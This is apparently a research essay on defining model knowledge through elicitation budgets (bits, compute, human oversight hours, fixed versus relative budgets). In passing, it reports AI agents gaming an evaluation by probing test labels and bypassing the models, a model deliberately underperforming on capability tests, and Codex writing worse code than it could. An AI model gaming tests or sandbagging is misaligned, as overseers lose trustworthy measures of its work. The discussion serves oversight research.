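length of P in bits + log₂(running time of P)

among all programs P that reach the performance bar.

The logarithm in Levin's measure comes from the number of steps a blind search takes. If someone tries all possible programs and gives shorter ones a larger share of the time, finding and running a program of length l that takes t steps requires roughly 2ˡ × t steps in total. The logarithm of that total is l + log₂ t, so Levin's measure includes searching as well as running, provided the searcher can recognize a correct result.

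In practice, running time adds very little to the total. A 100-token answer from the example model takes about 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP, which adds 40 bits. Repeating all of pretraining for each answer would take 8.4 × 10²² FLOP and add 76 bits. The extra 36 bits would be negligible in a budget of several thousand.

Factoring also still passes the threshold. If the smaller prime has 50 digits, trying every divisor takes up to 10⁵⁰ divisions, which adds 166 bits and brings the total to about 500. That is far less than the program that elicits mathematics from Olmo3-32B, yet a computer performing 10¹⁸ divisions per second could need 3 × 10²⁴ years to finish the factoring.

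Levin's formula errs in the other direction on searching, overestimating the work because it assumes the search gets no feedback. Finding a particular 4,358-bit program blindly would take around 2⁴³⁵⁸ attempts, but researchers found one with ordinary training methods, which use feedback to move toward a solution.

An investigator could give running time more weight, for example by adding 100 bits for each doubling, but nothing in the theory supports a particular number. The investigator would also have to decide whether running time includes one-off fine-tuning or only the time per answer, and still choose a budget for the total.

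Separate limits on program length and FLOP per answer are easier to interpret. Limits of 10,000 bits and 10¹⁵ FLOP would rule out trying every divisor but allow short prompts and some reasoning. They would still not account for the labelled data and people needed to find a good program.

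## Human oversight effort as the unit

Bits, parameters and FLOP leave out the people who write labels, check answers and look for a procedure that works. Human effort can itself be the unit:

H(M, Q, δ) is the fewest skill-weighted hours of human work that any permitted procedure requires to bring M's accuracy on held-out questions from Q to at least δ.

If person i works hᵢ hours at weight wᵢ, the total effort is w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … The hours cover labelling, checking, designing prompts and running experiments, including failed ones. The figures below are made up for illustration.

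| Work | Hours | Weight | Weighted hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling 200 easy questions | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Checking 30 hard answers | 30 | 5 | 150 |
| Writing and testing prompts | 8 | 3 | 24 |
| Running experiments | 12 | 3 | 36 |
| Total | 60 | | 220 |

The 200 easy labels dominate a count of examples but make up less than a twentieth of the effort.

Wages are a convenient source of weights, but they imply that five hours of unskilled work can replace one hour of an expert's, which is often false. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* models the chance of successful oversight from the capabilities of the overseer and the system. Each has an oversight rating that rises with general intelligence, but the rating is flat where the overseer or system is either incompetent at the task or already as good as the task allows. If that is right, the value of extra skill depends on the task, and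 one fixed weight per person will be wrong for some questions.

The argument for this unit is that human judgment is the scarce input in oversight. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, give the example of a model that writes complex software. An overseer wants to elicit what the model knows about security flaws in the code, but reliable labels for subtly insecure code would be extremely expensive. If eliciting this knowledge takes 10,000 expert hours and the overseer has only 500, the overseer cannot use it, however few bits or gradient steps the elicitation takes.

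### Good labels and cheap labels

Mallen and Belrose trained Llama 3 8B on weak labels and then on good ones, varying how they split a fixed budget between the two. The budget could buy a few good labels or many weak ones. The good labels were the correct answers to standard yes-or-no language tasks, and the weak labels came from a fine-tuned model with 0.5 billion parameters.

The prices were assumptions. A good label cost $1 in a fictitious currency and a weak one usually cost $0.10, so a dollar can stand for an hour of expert work and a weak label for six minutes. Averaged over five tasks, the best split fell into three regimes:

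- **Up to $64:** spend everything on weak labels, because even these are too few to finish training the model.
- **$256 to $512:** buy many weak labels and some good ones. The weak labels bring the model close to the best they can achieve, after which good labels add more per dollar.
- **$1,024 and above:** buy only good labels.

The table gives their results for three of the tasks, with label counts calculated assuming they spent the whole budget.

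| Budget | Best accuracy | Share of labels that were weak | Total labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| $65 | 70% | 100% | 650 |
| $257 | 77% | 90% | about 1,350 |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% | about 1,400 |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% | about 4,100 |

The two middle rows use almost the same number of labels, but one costs four times as much as the other. A budget of 1,500 examples would allow both, while a budget of 500 hours would allow only the cheaper one. (The weak labels in the $1,025 row account for only about 4% of the money, so it nearly fits the third regime.)

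No person labelled anything for these experiments, and a small model's mistakes may differ from those of a person in a hurry. Mallen and Belrose also say it is unclear how closely their tasks resemble ones that challenge human experts.

Larger models needed fewer examples. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% on a set of exam questions after fine-tuning on ten examples, the minimum that OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepted. The post *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* suggests that if large models also learn more from each example in reinforcement learning, the best strategy may be to collect far fewer labels and put much more effort into each. An overseer with 500 hours could then spend 50 hours on each of ten labels.

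Poor labels are useful at all partly because of weak-to-strong generalization, which Burns and colleagues reported in 2023. A strong pretrained model fine-tuned on a weaker model's labels often becomes more accurate than those labels. Researchers measure the effect as the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (accuracy achieved − weak accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − weak accuracy).

If the weak model scores 60%, and the strong model scores 75% after training on the weak model's labels and 80% after training on correct ones, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.75. The improvement over the weak labels must have come from the strong model, so it is fairly direct evidence of elicitation.

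### Elicitation without labels

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, removed the outside labels altogether. Their algorithm, internal coherence maximization (ICM), searches for a set of true-or-false labels D with a high score

U(D) = α × P(D) − I(D).

P(D) adds up the log-probabilities that the model assigns to each label given all the others. I(D) counts contradictions, such as two different answers to one mathematics problem both marked true. The constant α sets the relative weight of the two terms in the score. The search starts from about eight random labels. It then repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises, and occasionally if it falls.

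Llama models fine-tuned on these labels were 77.0% accurate at judging mathematics solutions and 90.9% accurate at judging whether common claims were true, compared with 78.1% and 92.0% for models fine-tuned on correct labels. People do badly at telling which of two blog posts a man wrote. Human annotators were 60% accurate on this task, while ICM and correct labels both gave about 80%.

Such a method takes almost no human effort, since someone only has to describe the task and write a rule for contradictions, but it takes substantial compute. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, in *eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, point out that the number of passes ICM makes through the model grows with the square of the number of examples. Labelling 256 examples takes at least 33,000 passes, and took them hours on four high-end processors. A simpler method, which feeds the model's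 own predictions back to it as examples, labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes and came close to ICM on several datasets.

ICM still requires some human work that is easy to overlook. When Shrivastava and colleagues ran it with the original settings on a dataset of chatbot answers, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%. Someone has to decide when to stop, which is hard without correct labels. Wen and colleagues also accept that people must still check whether the model interprets a concept as they intended. In a test they designed to fail, the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, and ICM did no better than guessing. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory that fits this result. In this theory, the most coherent set of labels is the one with the shortest description under the pretrained model, so these methods find distinctions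 that are already likely under the model, which would not include a personal preference for poems that mention the sun.

A harder set of tests followed. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested the simpler feedback method and several classifiers that read a model's internal activity, though not ICM itself. No technique was reliable:

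- **A distracting feature.** When the prompt described a character who agreed with one of two mathematics solutions, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points. When the prompt asked whether political statements were factually correct, nearly all the methods produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their truth.
- **Unbalanced data.** With training sets of computer commands that were 99% or 100% safe, no method that learned from those sets ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one more than 75% of the time. Guessing gives 50%.
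- **Questions without an answer.** Methods were about as confident about political value judgments as about mathematics.

The researchers could see these failures because they had the correct labels. They warn that in real use a failure could go unnoticed until it caused serious harm. H can therefore mean either the effort of getting answers that reach the bar or the effort of getting them and confirming that they reach it. If an expert needs two hours to check one answer, checking 100 takes 200 hours, even when the elicitation took an afternoon. The argument from scarce judgment is a reason to include the checking, because an overseer can't rely on answers that may be wrong.

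### Questions that nobody can label

For some questions, no amount of human effort produces a reliable label. Adding people helps when their mistakes are independent and each is right more than half the time. If each is right 60% of the time, a majority vote of about 40 people is right 90% of the time. But if a tampered video fools most viewers, so that each is right only 40% of the time, every additional vote makes the wrong answer more likely to win. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that human judgment is systematically flawed in this way on many alignment research tasks, much as whole scientific fields have refused to adopt well-supported ideas.

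If every permitted procedure needs such labels, none reaches the threshold and H has no smallest value. Treating H as infinite would mean the model doesn't know about the tampering. Leaving H undefined leaves the question open, which seems more accurate because the failure reflects the limits of the labellers. Neither choice helps with the tampered camera, the kind of case that made people want a definition. A label-free procedure might still extract the right answer in a few hours, but nobody could directly confirm that the answer was right.

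More effort can push this limit back. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* notes that a person can spend a week evaluating something an AI agent produced in five minutes, which is 480 times as long if the week is 40 hours. It suggests that human evaluation may fail broadly only when models are highly superhuman, but that models may have advantages at particular tasks sooner, such as recognizing the owner of an anonymous account from their writing style.

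Another reply is to spend the effort on easier questions and carry the result over. If 1,000 easy labels take five minutes each, they cost about 83 hours, however hard the final questions are. This is called easy-to-hard generalization, and it rests on three assumptions:

- The model has answers to the hard questions.
- Whatever training picks out on the easy questions also tracks the truth on the hard ones.
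- The easy labels rule out other features that would fit them equally well.

Mallen and Belrose give some support for the first two. In their experiments, a few dozen or a few hundred examples were often enough for a model to answer new, unrelated questions with nontrivial accuracy. They think the best explanation is that pretraining had already taught the model roughly how to answer such questions.

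Canavan and colleagues got less encouraging results. They trained a classifier on statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used it to tell safe computer commands from malicious ones. It ranked pairs correctly 87% of the time with Llama 3.1 70B but only 67% with the 8B version. On the political statements, it too followed political leaning instead of truth. Combining easy labels with label-free methods helped in some tests but not reliably.

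The third assumption is weakest in the tampered-camera case. A human simulator and a direct translator give the same answers about every scene people can judge, so labels for those scenes can't distinguish them.

### Comparing investigators with users

Evaluators can base a budget in hours on the effort available to the people whose use of a model they want to limit. Redwood Research makes this argument about dangerous abilities. Suppose a developer wants to know what lone terrorists could get a model to do, and hires 100 full-time contractors to try. The contractors outnumber the terrorists likely to try, and each is probably more skilled. If the contractors fail, the terrorists will probably fail too, so the developer can assess the test by comparing the two groups' labor and skills.

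Under this definition of knowledge, "known" would mean "known for these users". If the contractors spend 16,000 hours without reaching the performance bar, that is good evidence that a less skilled group with 1,000 hours couldn't elicit the answers either. It isn't proof, because the less skilled group could get lucky or know something the contractors don't.

Redwood Research limits the argument to a fixed model in a fixed setting. It also distinguishes what people can get a model to do from what the model may do by itself when an input in real use unlocks an ability. If a model is deliberately underperforming, using contractors who are more numerous and more skilled than terrorists doesn't settle whether the test has found its real ability.

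The setting rarely stays the same. Redwood Research warns that better training methods or surrounding software could make an openly released model much more dangerous over time. It recommends repeating the tests as methods improve, which lets a developer respond as long as the model stays secure on the developer's servers.

### When the tools improve

Repeating the tests makes sense for assessing risk, but it exposes a problem for a definition of knowledge. Suppose a model counts as knowing something if people can elicit it within a limit of 100 hours. If better tools reduce the effort from 1,000 hours to 10, the model goes from not knowing to knowing even though its weights never changed.

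For example, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues compared human and AI attempts to train a 4-billion-parameter model to judge which of two chatbot responses is better, using a weaker model's labels. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods, and their best result recovered 0.23 of the performance gap. Nine AI agents then worked from the same pretrained model for five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and recovered 0.97.

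The 0.97 is probably too high. The agents could submit unlimited test predictions, and they sometimes worked out test labels by submitting both possible answers and comparing the scores. The best method transferred to mathematics and coding data, but another top method gave no significant gain when the researchers tried it on a production model.

Some tools reduce the human effort needed across many models. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained a single adapter that makes models fine-tuned in different ways describe the behaviors they learned. People have to build the adapter only once, and applying it to each further model takes very little work.

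A defender can reply that hours measure access to the model's information, not its content. A password opens an encrypted file without changing what is in it, and an overseer has good reason to care whether anyone has the password. Naming a date and a set of tools makes claims about hours precise, for example "500 hours with the methods of 2024, and 5 with those of 2026". But a quantity that changes while the weights stay the same describes a relation between a model and a group of people, so it can't by itself define what the model knows, which was the original aim.

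This objection applies less to units such as bits or FLOP, because a new discovery lowers only the estimate of how many are needed, not the true number. Hours, by contrast, include the time spent finding the procedure, which depends on what other people have already invented.

Low effort also doesn't show that the answers came from the model. In an hour, someone can download a large dataset and start a training run that teaches a model a new skill. On the coding problems, some of Wen and Qiu's agents wrote and ran tests to find out which solutions worked, bypassing both models. A budget in hours therefore also needs a limit on the information that people and their tools supply.

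## Fixed budgets and budgets set as a share of pretraining

Choosing a unit still leaves open how many of those units are too many. An investigator can set the budget b in two simple ways:

- **Fixed budget:** every model gets the same b, such as 100 labelled examples or 10,000 bits.
- **Relative budget:** b is a set share of what the model's pretraining cost, such as 1% of its compute or 1% of its data.

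A budget set as a share of pretraining must use a unit that also measures pretraining, such as compute or tokens. Labelled examples don't work because pretraining text has no labels. The ELK problem statement allows about as much computation as the original training, which in effect sets the share near 100%.

For the hypothetical model, 1% of pretraining is 8.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP or 20 billion tokens. The two limits are equivalent if the model reads each token once. But an investigator who makes 1,000 passes over 20 million tokens uses 1% of the pretraining compute and only 0.001% of the pretraining data.

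### The case for a fixed budget

A fixed budget limits how much an investigator can teach a model, whatever the model's size. At 50 bits per arbitrary fact, a budget of 10,000 bits can supply at most 200 facts, far too few to pass a broad medical exam.

Fixed budgets also make results comparable across models. If two models each get 100 examples and only one reaches the required performance, the difference comes from the models, or from how well the method suits them. With a relative budget, one model might pass only because more pretraining gave it a larger budget.

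With a fixed budget, anyone who can run the model can check the verdict. A relative budget also requires knowing how much compute pretraining used, which is often proprietary, as the RAND Forecasting Initiative notes. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI development, estimates some undisclosed figures from benchmark scores. On models with known training compute, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so a 1% budget based on such an estimate could easily be double or half the correct size. The budget would also be partly circular, because higher benchmark scores would raise the compute estimate and therefore the budget.

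### The case for a relative budget

If a model pretrained on 2 trillion tokens needs only a million more to answer well, those million tokens probably didn't supply most of the ability. *LIMA* illustrates this with a model fine-tuned on 1,000 examples. People rated the model's responses as equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases and Bard's in 58%. If the model pretrained on 2 trillion tokens were fine-tuned on 1,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each, it would be trained on one two-millionth as much text as in pretraining.

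But these ratings measure preference, and the LIMA version of Llama 3 8B did poorly at mathematics. The argument is strongest for style and instruction following, where the model needs little new content.

A relative budget also works better for very small models. Pretraining a model with 100 million parameters on 1 billion tokens takes 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, which is less than a fixed budget of 10¹⁸ FLOP. Under that fixed budget, a network of that size with random weights would count as knowing everything that pretraining could teach it. A budget of 1% of pretraining compute avoids this because it never covers the whole of pretraining.

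### OpenAI's definition for Codex

OpenAI used a relative standard in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), its paper on Codex, a model that writes programs. In an appendix, OpenAI counts a model as capable of a task if it can be made to perform it by prompting, by direct changes to its internals, or by "fine-tuning on a much smaller quantity of data than used in pre-training".

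The researchers needed this definition to say when a model is misaligned with its user. They call a model misaligned if it gives a worse answer than the user wants even though it can give the better answer and can tell when the user wants it. To test Codex, they put three solved examples before each of 158 programming problems. Codex wrote worse code when the examples contained subtle bugs than when they were correct, and the gap grew with model size. Adding an instruction to write correct code helped only a little.

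Codex wrote better code when prompted with correct examples, so the researchers could show that it was capable of better code without fine-tuning it. However, they assumed that they could easily fine-tune it to detect the instruction. Their conclusion that Codex was misaligned therefore depends partly on how much fine-tuning this would take, which they did not measure.

The definition is too loose to serve as a budget. It doesn't specify a number for "much smaller", so 20 billion tokens would qualify when compared with 2 trillion. It counts only the amount of data, so repeated passes over the same data don't add to the total. Its conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a model that fails them may still be capable. It also allows any other technique that "harnesses capabilities latent in the model rather than adding new capabilities", which assumes the distinction that a budget is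 supposed to draw.

A second sufficient condition in the appendix does not depend on elicitation cost. A model is capable of X if it is capable of some other task Y and is known to need X for Y. The predictor in the tampered-camera case has to track the tampering to predict the video, so it would count as capable of tracking the tampering. This doesn't show that it can report the tampering in words, and it is hard to establish that a real model can't do Y without X.

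### Gains compared with training cost

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, also measure costs against the original training. They reviewed techniques for improving a finished model and recorded the one-off cost of each as a share of the model's training compute. They measured the benefit as a compute-equivalent gain (CEG):

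CEG = C′ / C,

where C is the compute used to train the model and C′ is the compute that would have been needed to reach the improved score without the technique. For example, Toolformer is a model with 6.7 billion parameters, fine-tuned to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine. On several benchmarks it outperformed GPT-3, which took an estimated 20 times as much compute to train, so its CEG was above 20.

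Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training and sometimes less than 0.01%. The table gives some of their estimates.

| Technique | One-off cost | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Using a web browser (WebGPT) | about 0.01% | over 13 on answering questions |
| Training a verifier to choose among 100 answers | about 0.05% | over 26 on mathematics |
| Using several tools (Toolformer) | about 0.1% | over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates |
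| Training on human instructions and preferences (InstructGPT) | about 0.31% | over 3,900 on following instructions, none on many other tasks |
| Training a small model on a larger model's explanations | about 2.5% | about 10 on a range of tasks |
| Training on cleaned science and mathematics text | about 10% | about 5 on science, over 67 on mathematics |

A 1% budget would allow the first four techniques in the table and exclude the last two, which look most like teaching. But WebGPT, which uses the smallest share of pretraining of any technique in the table, gets its information from the web. Using a small share is therefore evidence of elicitation only if the permitted procedures exclude outside sources.

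A large CEG doesn't settle whether a model already had a skill either, because targeted training could produce one even if it taught the skill from scratch. Davidson and colleagues compare each technique with more training on general text, which teaches a narrow skill slowly, rather than with training on data chosen for the task. InstructGPT's fine-tuning used 0.31% as much compute as the original training and matched the effect of scaling up training compute thousands of times, but the model may not have already known how to follow instructions.

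The estimates are also rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, left out the cost of human labor, and say they are not highly confident in any single CEG.

### What 1% of pretraining can buy

One per cent sounds small, but for the example model it pays for this much training:

(8.4 × 10²⁰) / (6 × 7 × 10⁹) = 2 × 10¹⁰ tokens.

A budget of 20 billion tokens is as much text as 100,000 textbooks of 200,000 tokens each. In the experiments on implanted beliefs, 1 to 5 million tokens were typically enough to install one detailed false story, so at that rate 20 billion would install at least 4,000. An investigator could also use the tokens to teach French to a model that had never seen any, and held-out questions wouldn't reveal that the model had learned it from this training.

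For larger models, 1% buys far more. In July 2026, Epoch AI still listed xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. One per cent of that is 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and

(5 × 10²⁴) / (8.4 × 10²²) ≈ 60.

The budget for eliciting an answer from Grok 4 would therefore be about 60 times the compute needed to pretrain the example model. It would also be enough to train real models such as DeepSeek-v2 or Qwen-2, whose training compute Epoch AI puts at 1.0 × 10²⁴ and 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, respectively.

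The Grok 4 figure is uncertain because it relies on public statements from xAI that Epoch AI describes as often vague. It may also include a lot of compute that wasn't used for pretraining. Palazzolo reports in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* that xAI said it used ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. But even if half the total went to reinforcement learning, 1% of the rest would still be enough to pretrain the example model 30 times.

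With a budget this large, an investigator could train a second model from scratch on the subject of the test. The "elicitation procedure" would send every question to the second model and return its answers. The procedure would answer held-out questions well enough to pass and stay within the budget, so the definition would credit Grok 4 with the second model's knowledge.

Requiring the answers to come from the original model would not solve the problem, because the investigator could still teach that model the subject. The investigator could fine-tune it on the second model's answers, or skip the second model and train the original directly on the same text.

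A smaller share helps with only one model at a time. The table shows what different shares allow for the example model and for a model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Share of pretraining | Further training for the example model | Budget for the larger model | Equivalent in pretraining runs of the example model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 billion tokens | 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 60 |
| 0.01% | 200 million tokens | 5 × 10²² FLOP | 0.6 |
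| 0.0001% | 2 million tokens | 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 0.006 |

If the budget is one millionth of pretraining, the example model gets 2 million tokens, about enough for one or two of the implanted stories. The larger model's budget would still be enough to train a separate 1-billion-parameter model on 83 billion tokens. A share small enough to prevent this would leave the example model with almost no budget.

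A budget set as a share of pretraining compute also grows quickly from older models to newer ones. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a 1% budget becomes 125 times as large in three years. If a new model passes a test that a model from three years earlier failed, the reason may be that the investigator had 125 times as much compute to teach it.

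### Wasteful pretraining

Under a relative budget, a developer can make a model count as knowing more by wasting compute. Suppose a developer pretrains the example model, then runs the same 2 trillion tokens through it again with a learning rate of zero. The weights don't change, but the pretraining compute doubles, so the 1% budget rises from 20 billion tokens to 40 billion. If teaching the model a subject takes 30 billion tokens, the model counts as knowing the subject after the second run but not before it.

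Developers are unlikely to do this on purpose, but they differ in efficiency. Epoch AI estimated from DeepSeek-v2's benchmark scores that its training took 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but the true figure was 1.0 × 10²⁴. A budget of 1% of pretraining compute would therefore be less than a quarter as large for DeepSeek-v2 as for a typical model with the same scores. Some of that gap may be error in the estimate, but a less efficient developer's model still gets a larger budget, which can only increase what the model is counted as knowing.

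When the budget is a share of training compute, newer models don't always get larger budgets. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, so a 1% budget would allow less effort for eliciting answers from GPT-5. That comparison counts only each model's final training run. If we also count experiments during development, GPT-5 probably took more compute, so its budget would be larger.

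One repair is to replace the compute actually used in pretraining with the least compute that could have produced a model of the same ability. Davidson and colleagues describe earlier research that calls this minimum a model's "intrinsic performance". Two identical models would then get identical budgets, however much compute their developers had wasted. But the minimum depends on which family of models and training methods is used to measure it. If investigators update it whenever methods improve, the budget for every existing model shrinks, and a model can count as knowing less even though it hasn't changed. Never updating it avoids this, but investigators then have to justify their choice of reference family. The budget can also still be too large, since 1% of the compute for an efficient large training run is enough to train a second model.

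### The same choice in cryptography

Cryptographers also define knowledge by what someone could compute with limited resources. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1985), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*, hold that a message conveys knowledge only if the recipient couldn't feasibly have computed it alone. They give the recipient polynomial time, in which the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, n, but note that their definitions would work with any time bound. Pass (2006), in *A Precise Computational Approach to Knowledge*, summarizes the approach as "A player knows only what he can feasibly compute", and argues that it can credit a player with too much knowledge. If a player takes n⁵⁰ steps in 1% of its interactions and n steps in the rest, a limit based on the worst case allows n⁵⁰ steps even when the player took only n. Micali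 and Pass introduced a stricter notion in *Local zero knowledge* (2006), which sets the limit close to the time actually spent. In Pass's version for proofs of knowledge, a player who takes t steps to convince someone that it knows a solution must be able to compute that solution in about 2t steps. Like a share of pretraining, this budget is relative, but it depends on the work done in one interaction rather than on everything the developer spent beforehand.

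### What a fixed budget can teach

A fixed budget avoids these problems, but someone has to choose its size. The 4,358-bit mathematics program that Vergara-Browne and colleagues found for Olmo3-32B fits a budget of 5,000 bits but not one of 4,000, and nothing about mathematics or the model makes 5,000 the better choice.

The more serious problem is that subjects differ in how much information it takes to teach them. Imagine an invented cipher that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another, according to a random key. There are 26! possible keys, so specifying one takes

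log₂(26!) ≈ 88 bits.

A prompt that states the cipher's key and explains how to use it fits easily within 10,000 bits. A capable model could then decode new messages, and it would count as knowing the cipher even though the investigator had just supplied the key. Held-out questions don't prevent this, because the same key decodes every message. A hundred labelled examples, each a coded sentence with its translation, would also be enough, since together they would reveal nearly every letter.

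A budget of 10,000 bits is more than 100 times what it takes to specify the cipher's key, but it may be far too small to elicit a broad ability that the model partly has. Olmo3-7B's best score on instruction following took a program 2,500 times that long. Some of those bits may have taught the model something new, but the budget would also exclude any that elicited what it already knew.

An investigator could set a separate budget for each subject, say 50 bits for the cipher and a million bits for instruction following. But 50 bits is a sensible limit for the cipher only because we know the key takes 88 bits. For most subjects, nobody knows the equivalent figure.

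### Taking the smaller budget

The fixed and relative rules fail in different places, so it is natural to combine them. If F is a fixed limit, s a share and C the cost of pretraining, the combined budget is

b = min(F, s × C).

Suppose F is 10¹⁸ FLOP and s is 1%.

| Model | Pretraining cost | 1% of pretraining | Combined budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million parameters, 1 billion tokens | 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP | 6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP | 6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP |
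| Example model | 8.4 × 10²² FLOP | 8.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 10¹⁸ FLOP |
| Largest published estimate | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 10¹⁸ FLOP |

Under the combined rule, the small model no longer gets a budget larger than its pretraining compute. The largest model no longer gets enough compute to train a copy of the example model, and wasting compute no longer raises its budget. Anything that counts as known under the combined rule also counts under each rule separately, so the combined rule is a cautious standard for claiming that a model knows something.

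With these figures, however, the relative part matters only for models whose pretraining took less than 10²⁰ FLOP. For the example model and anything larger, the combined rule is the same as the fixed budget and has the same problems. The limit of 10¹⁸ FLOP still lets the example model train on about 24 million tokens, enough to teach it the cipher or several of the implanted stories. A model with a trillion parameters could train on only about 170,000 tokens, since each token takes more compute. Whether the budget should grow with the number of parameters is a separate question.

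A cautious, low budget also excludes more of what a model knows. For example, a fixed limit of 100 examples would probably exclude the password-locked exam ability, which took a few hundred examples to recover.

The two limits can also use different units. An investigator might require a procedure to stay below both 10,000 bits and 1% of pretraining compute. The limit on bits would rule out training a second model on a large new dataset, because the dataset would take billions of bits. But it would allow teaching that needs very little data. A short program could contain the rules of a new board game and have the model learn by playing against itself. With 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP available, the model might become an expert at a game it had never encountered, and under the definition it would count as having known how to play well all along. A fixed limit on compute would shorten this practice, but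 the investigator would again have to decide how much practice is too much.

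## Budgets that scale with model size

A budget can also depend on how large the model is. If N is the number of parameters, N₀ the size of a reference model and b₀ the budget for that reference model, the rule is

b(N) = b₀ × (N/N₀)^γ.

With γ = 1, the budget rises in proportion to the parameter count. When γ is between 0 and 1, the budget rises more slowly. It stays fixed when γ is 0 and falls as models grow when γ is negative.

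This rule differs from setting the budget as a share of pretraining compute, which also depends on how much text the developer used. If two models each have 7 billion parameters, but one trained on 2 trillion tokens and the other on 16 trillion, their size-based budgets are equal, while 1% of pretraining compute is eight times as much for the second. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) estimated that, as compute C grows, it is most efficient to put most of the increase into larger models, with data growing only as C^0.27. Parameters would then grow as C^0.73, so a hundredfold increase in compute would multiply a size-based budget by about 29. Developers have since put much more of the increase into data, which makes the two rules diverge further.

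### Reasons for a rising or falling budget

One argument for a larger budget is that a larger model has more places where a fact may be stored. This supports a logarithmic rise at most, because the number of bits needed to point to one parameter grows with the logarithm of the parameter count, from about 33 bits for 7 billion parameters to about 39 for 700 billion.

The case for scaling the budget with model size is stronger when the budget is measured in compute, because each training token takes more FLOP in a larger model. Raising the FLOP budget in proportion to size lets every model train on the same number of tokens.

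LoRA adapters give another reason to scale the budget with model size. An adapter of rank r on square matrices of width d has 2r/d times as many parameters as the matrices. If the width quadruples and the number of layers stays the same, the matrices grow 16-fold and the adapter fourfold. A rule of "rank 1 for every model" therefore makes the budget grow as the square root of model size. But the rank is only a convenient setting, and newer adapters can have far fewer parameters than a rank-1 LoRA adapter.

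The argument for lowering the budget as models grow is that larger models are easier to adapt. A budget that is just enough to elicit what a small model knows may be much more than a large one needs, and an investigator could use the excess to teach the large model new knowledge.

### How much data pretraining replaces

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, provided early evidence that size makes adaptation easier. They trained models of many sizes to predict Python code, some from scratch and some after pretraining on ordinary text. For each fine-tuned model, they worked out how much extra Python a model of the same size would have needed to do equally well from scratch. They call this the effective data transferred, D_T, and found that

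D_T = k × D_F^α × N^β,

where D_F is the amount of fine-tuning data in characters and k is a constant. In one example, a model with 40 million parameters fine-tuned on 300,000 characters gained the equivalent of about 1,000 times as much Python.

For transfer from text to Python, α was 0.18 and β was 0.38. Ten times as many parameters therefore multiply D_T by 2.4, while ten times as much fine-tuning data multiplies it by only 1.5. Making the model ten times larger increases D_T about as much as making the fine-tuning set a hundred times larger. Hernandez and colleagues interpret α as a measure of how far apart the two kinds of text are, with smaller values meaning closer. They suggest that β reflects how well the type of network generalizes on the target text.

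To keep D_T constant as models grow, the fine-tuning data would have to shrink as N^(−β/α), or about N^(−2.1). A budget of 1 million characters at 7 billion parameters would fall to about 60 characters at 700 billion, or about one line of code. A model of that size is far larger than any tested, and the formula applies only when fine-tuning data is scarce. The exponent also depends on the pretraining data. When half of it was code in other programming languages, α fell to 0.096 and β stayed the same, so the fine-tuning data would have to shrink roughly as N⁻⁴.

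With more than about 100 million characters of Python to train on, models with 1 million parameters did better when trained from scratch than when pretrained first. Hernandez and colleagues call this harm from pretraining "ossification" and note that better training settings might have prevented it.

*An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) cites later work on bilingual models in which increasing model size helped fine-tuning more than adding pretraining data did. This is a modest reason to base a budget on model size instead of pretraining compute.

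### The fewest directions that are enough

Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, measured adaptability by the number of directions in which training can move the weights. They trained a short list of d numbers, z, and used a fixed random map P to spread its effect over all the model's parameters:

new weights = original weights + P(z).

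The intrinsic dimension is the smallest d that reaches a chosen share of the performance of full fine-tuning, here 90%. For example, if full fine-tuning gives 85% accuracy, the threshold is 76.5%. The table gives their estimates for two tasks: judging whether two sentences are paraphrases and judging whether two questions mean the same thing.

| Model | Paraphrases | Matching questions |
|---|---|---|
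| BERT-Base | 1,608 | 8,030 |
| BERT-Large | 1,037 | 1,200 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 896 | 896 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 207 | 774 |

The larger model in each pair needed fewer directions, but this depended partly on the method. A simpler random map reversed the order for BERT on paraphrases, where BERT-Base needed 1,861 directions and BERT-Large needed 2,493. Across more than a dozen models, intrinsic dimension generally fell as size increased.

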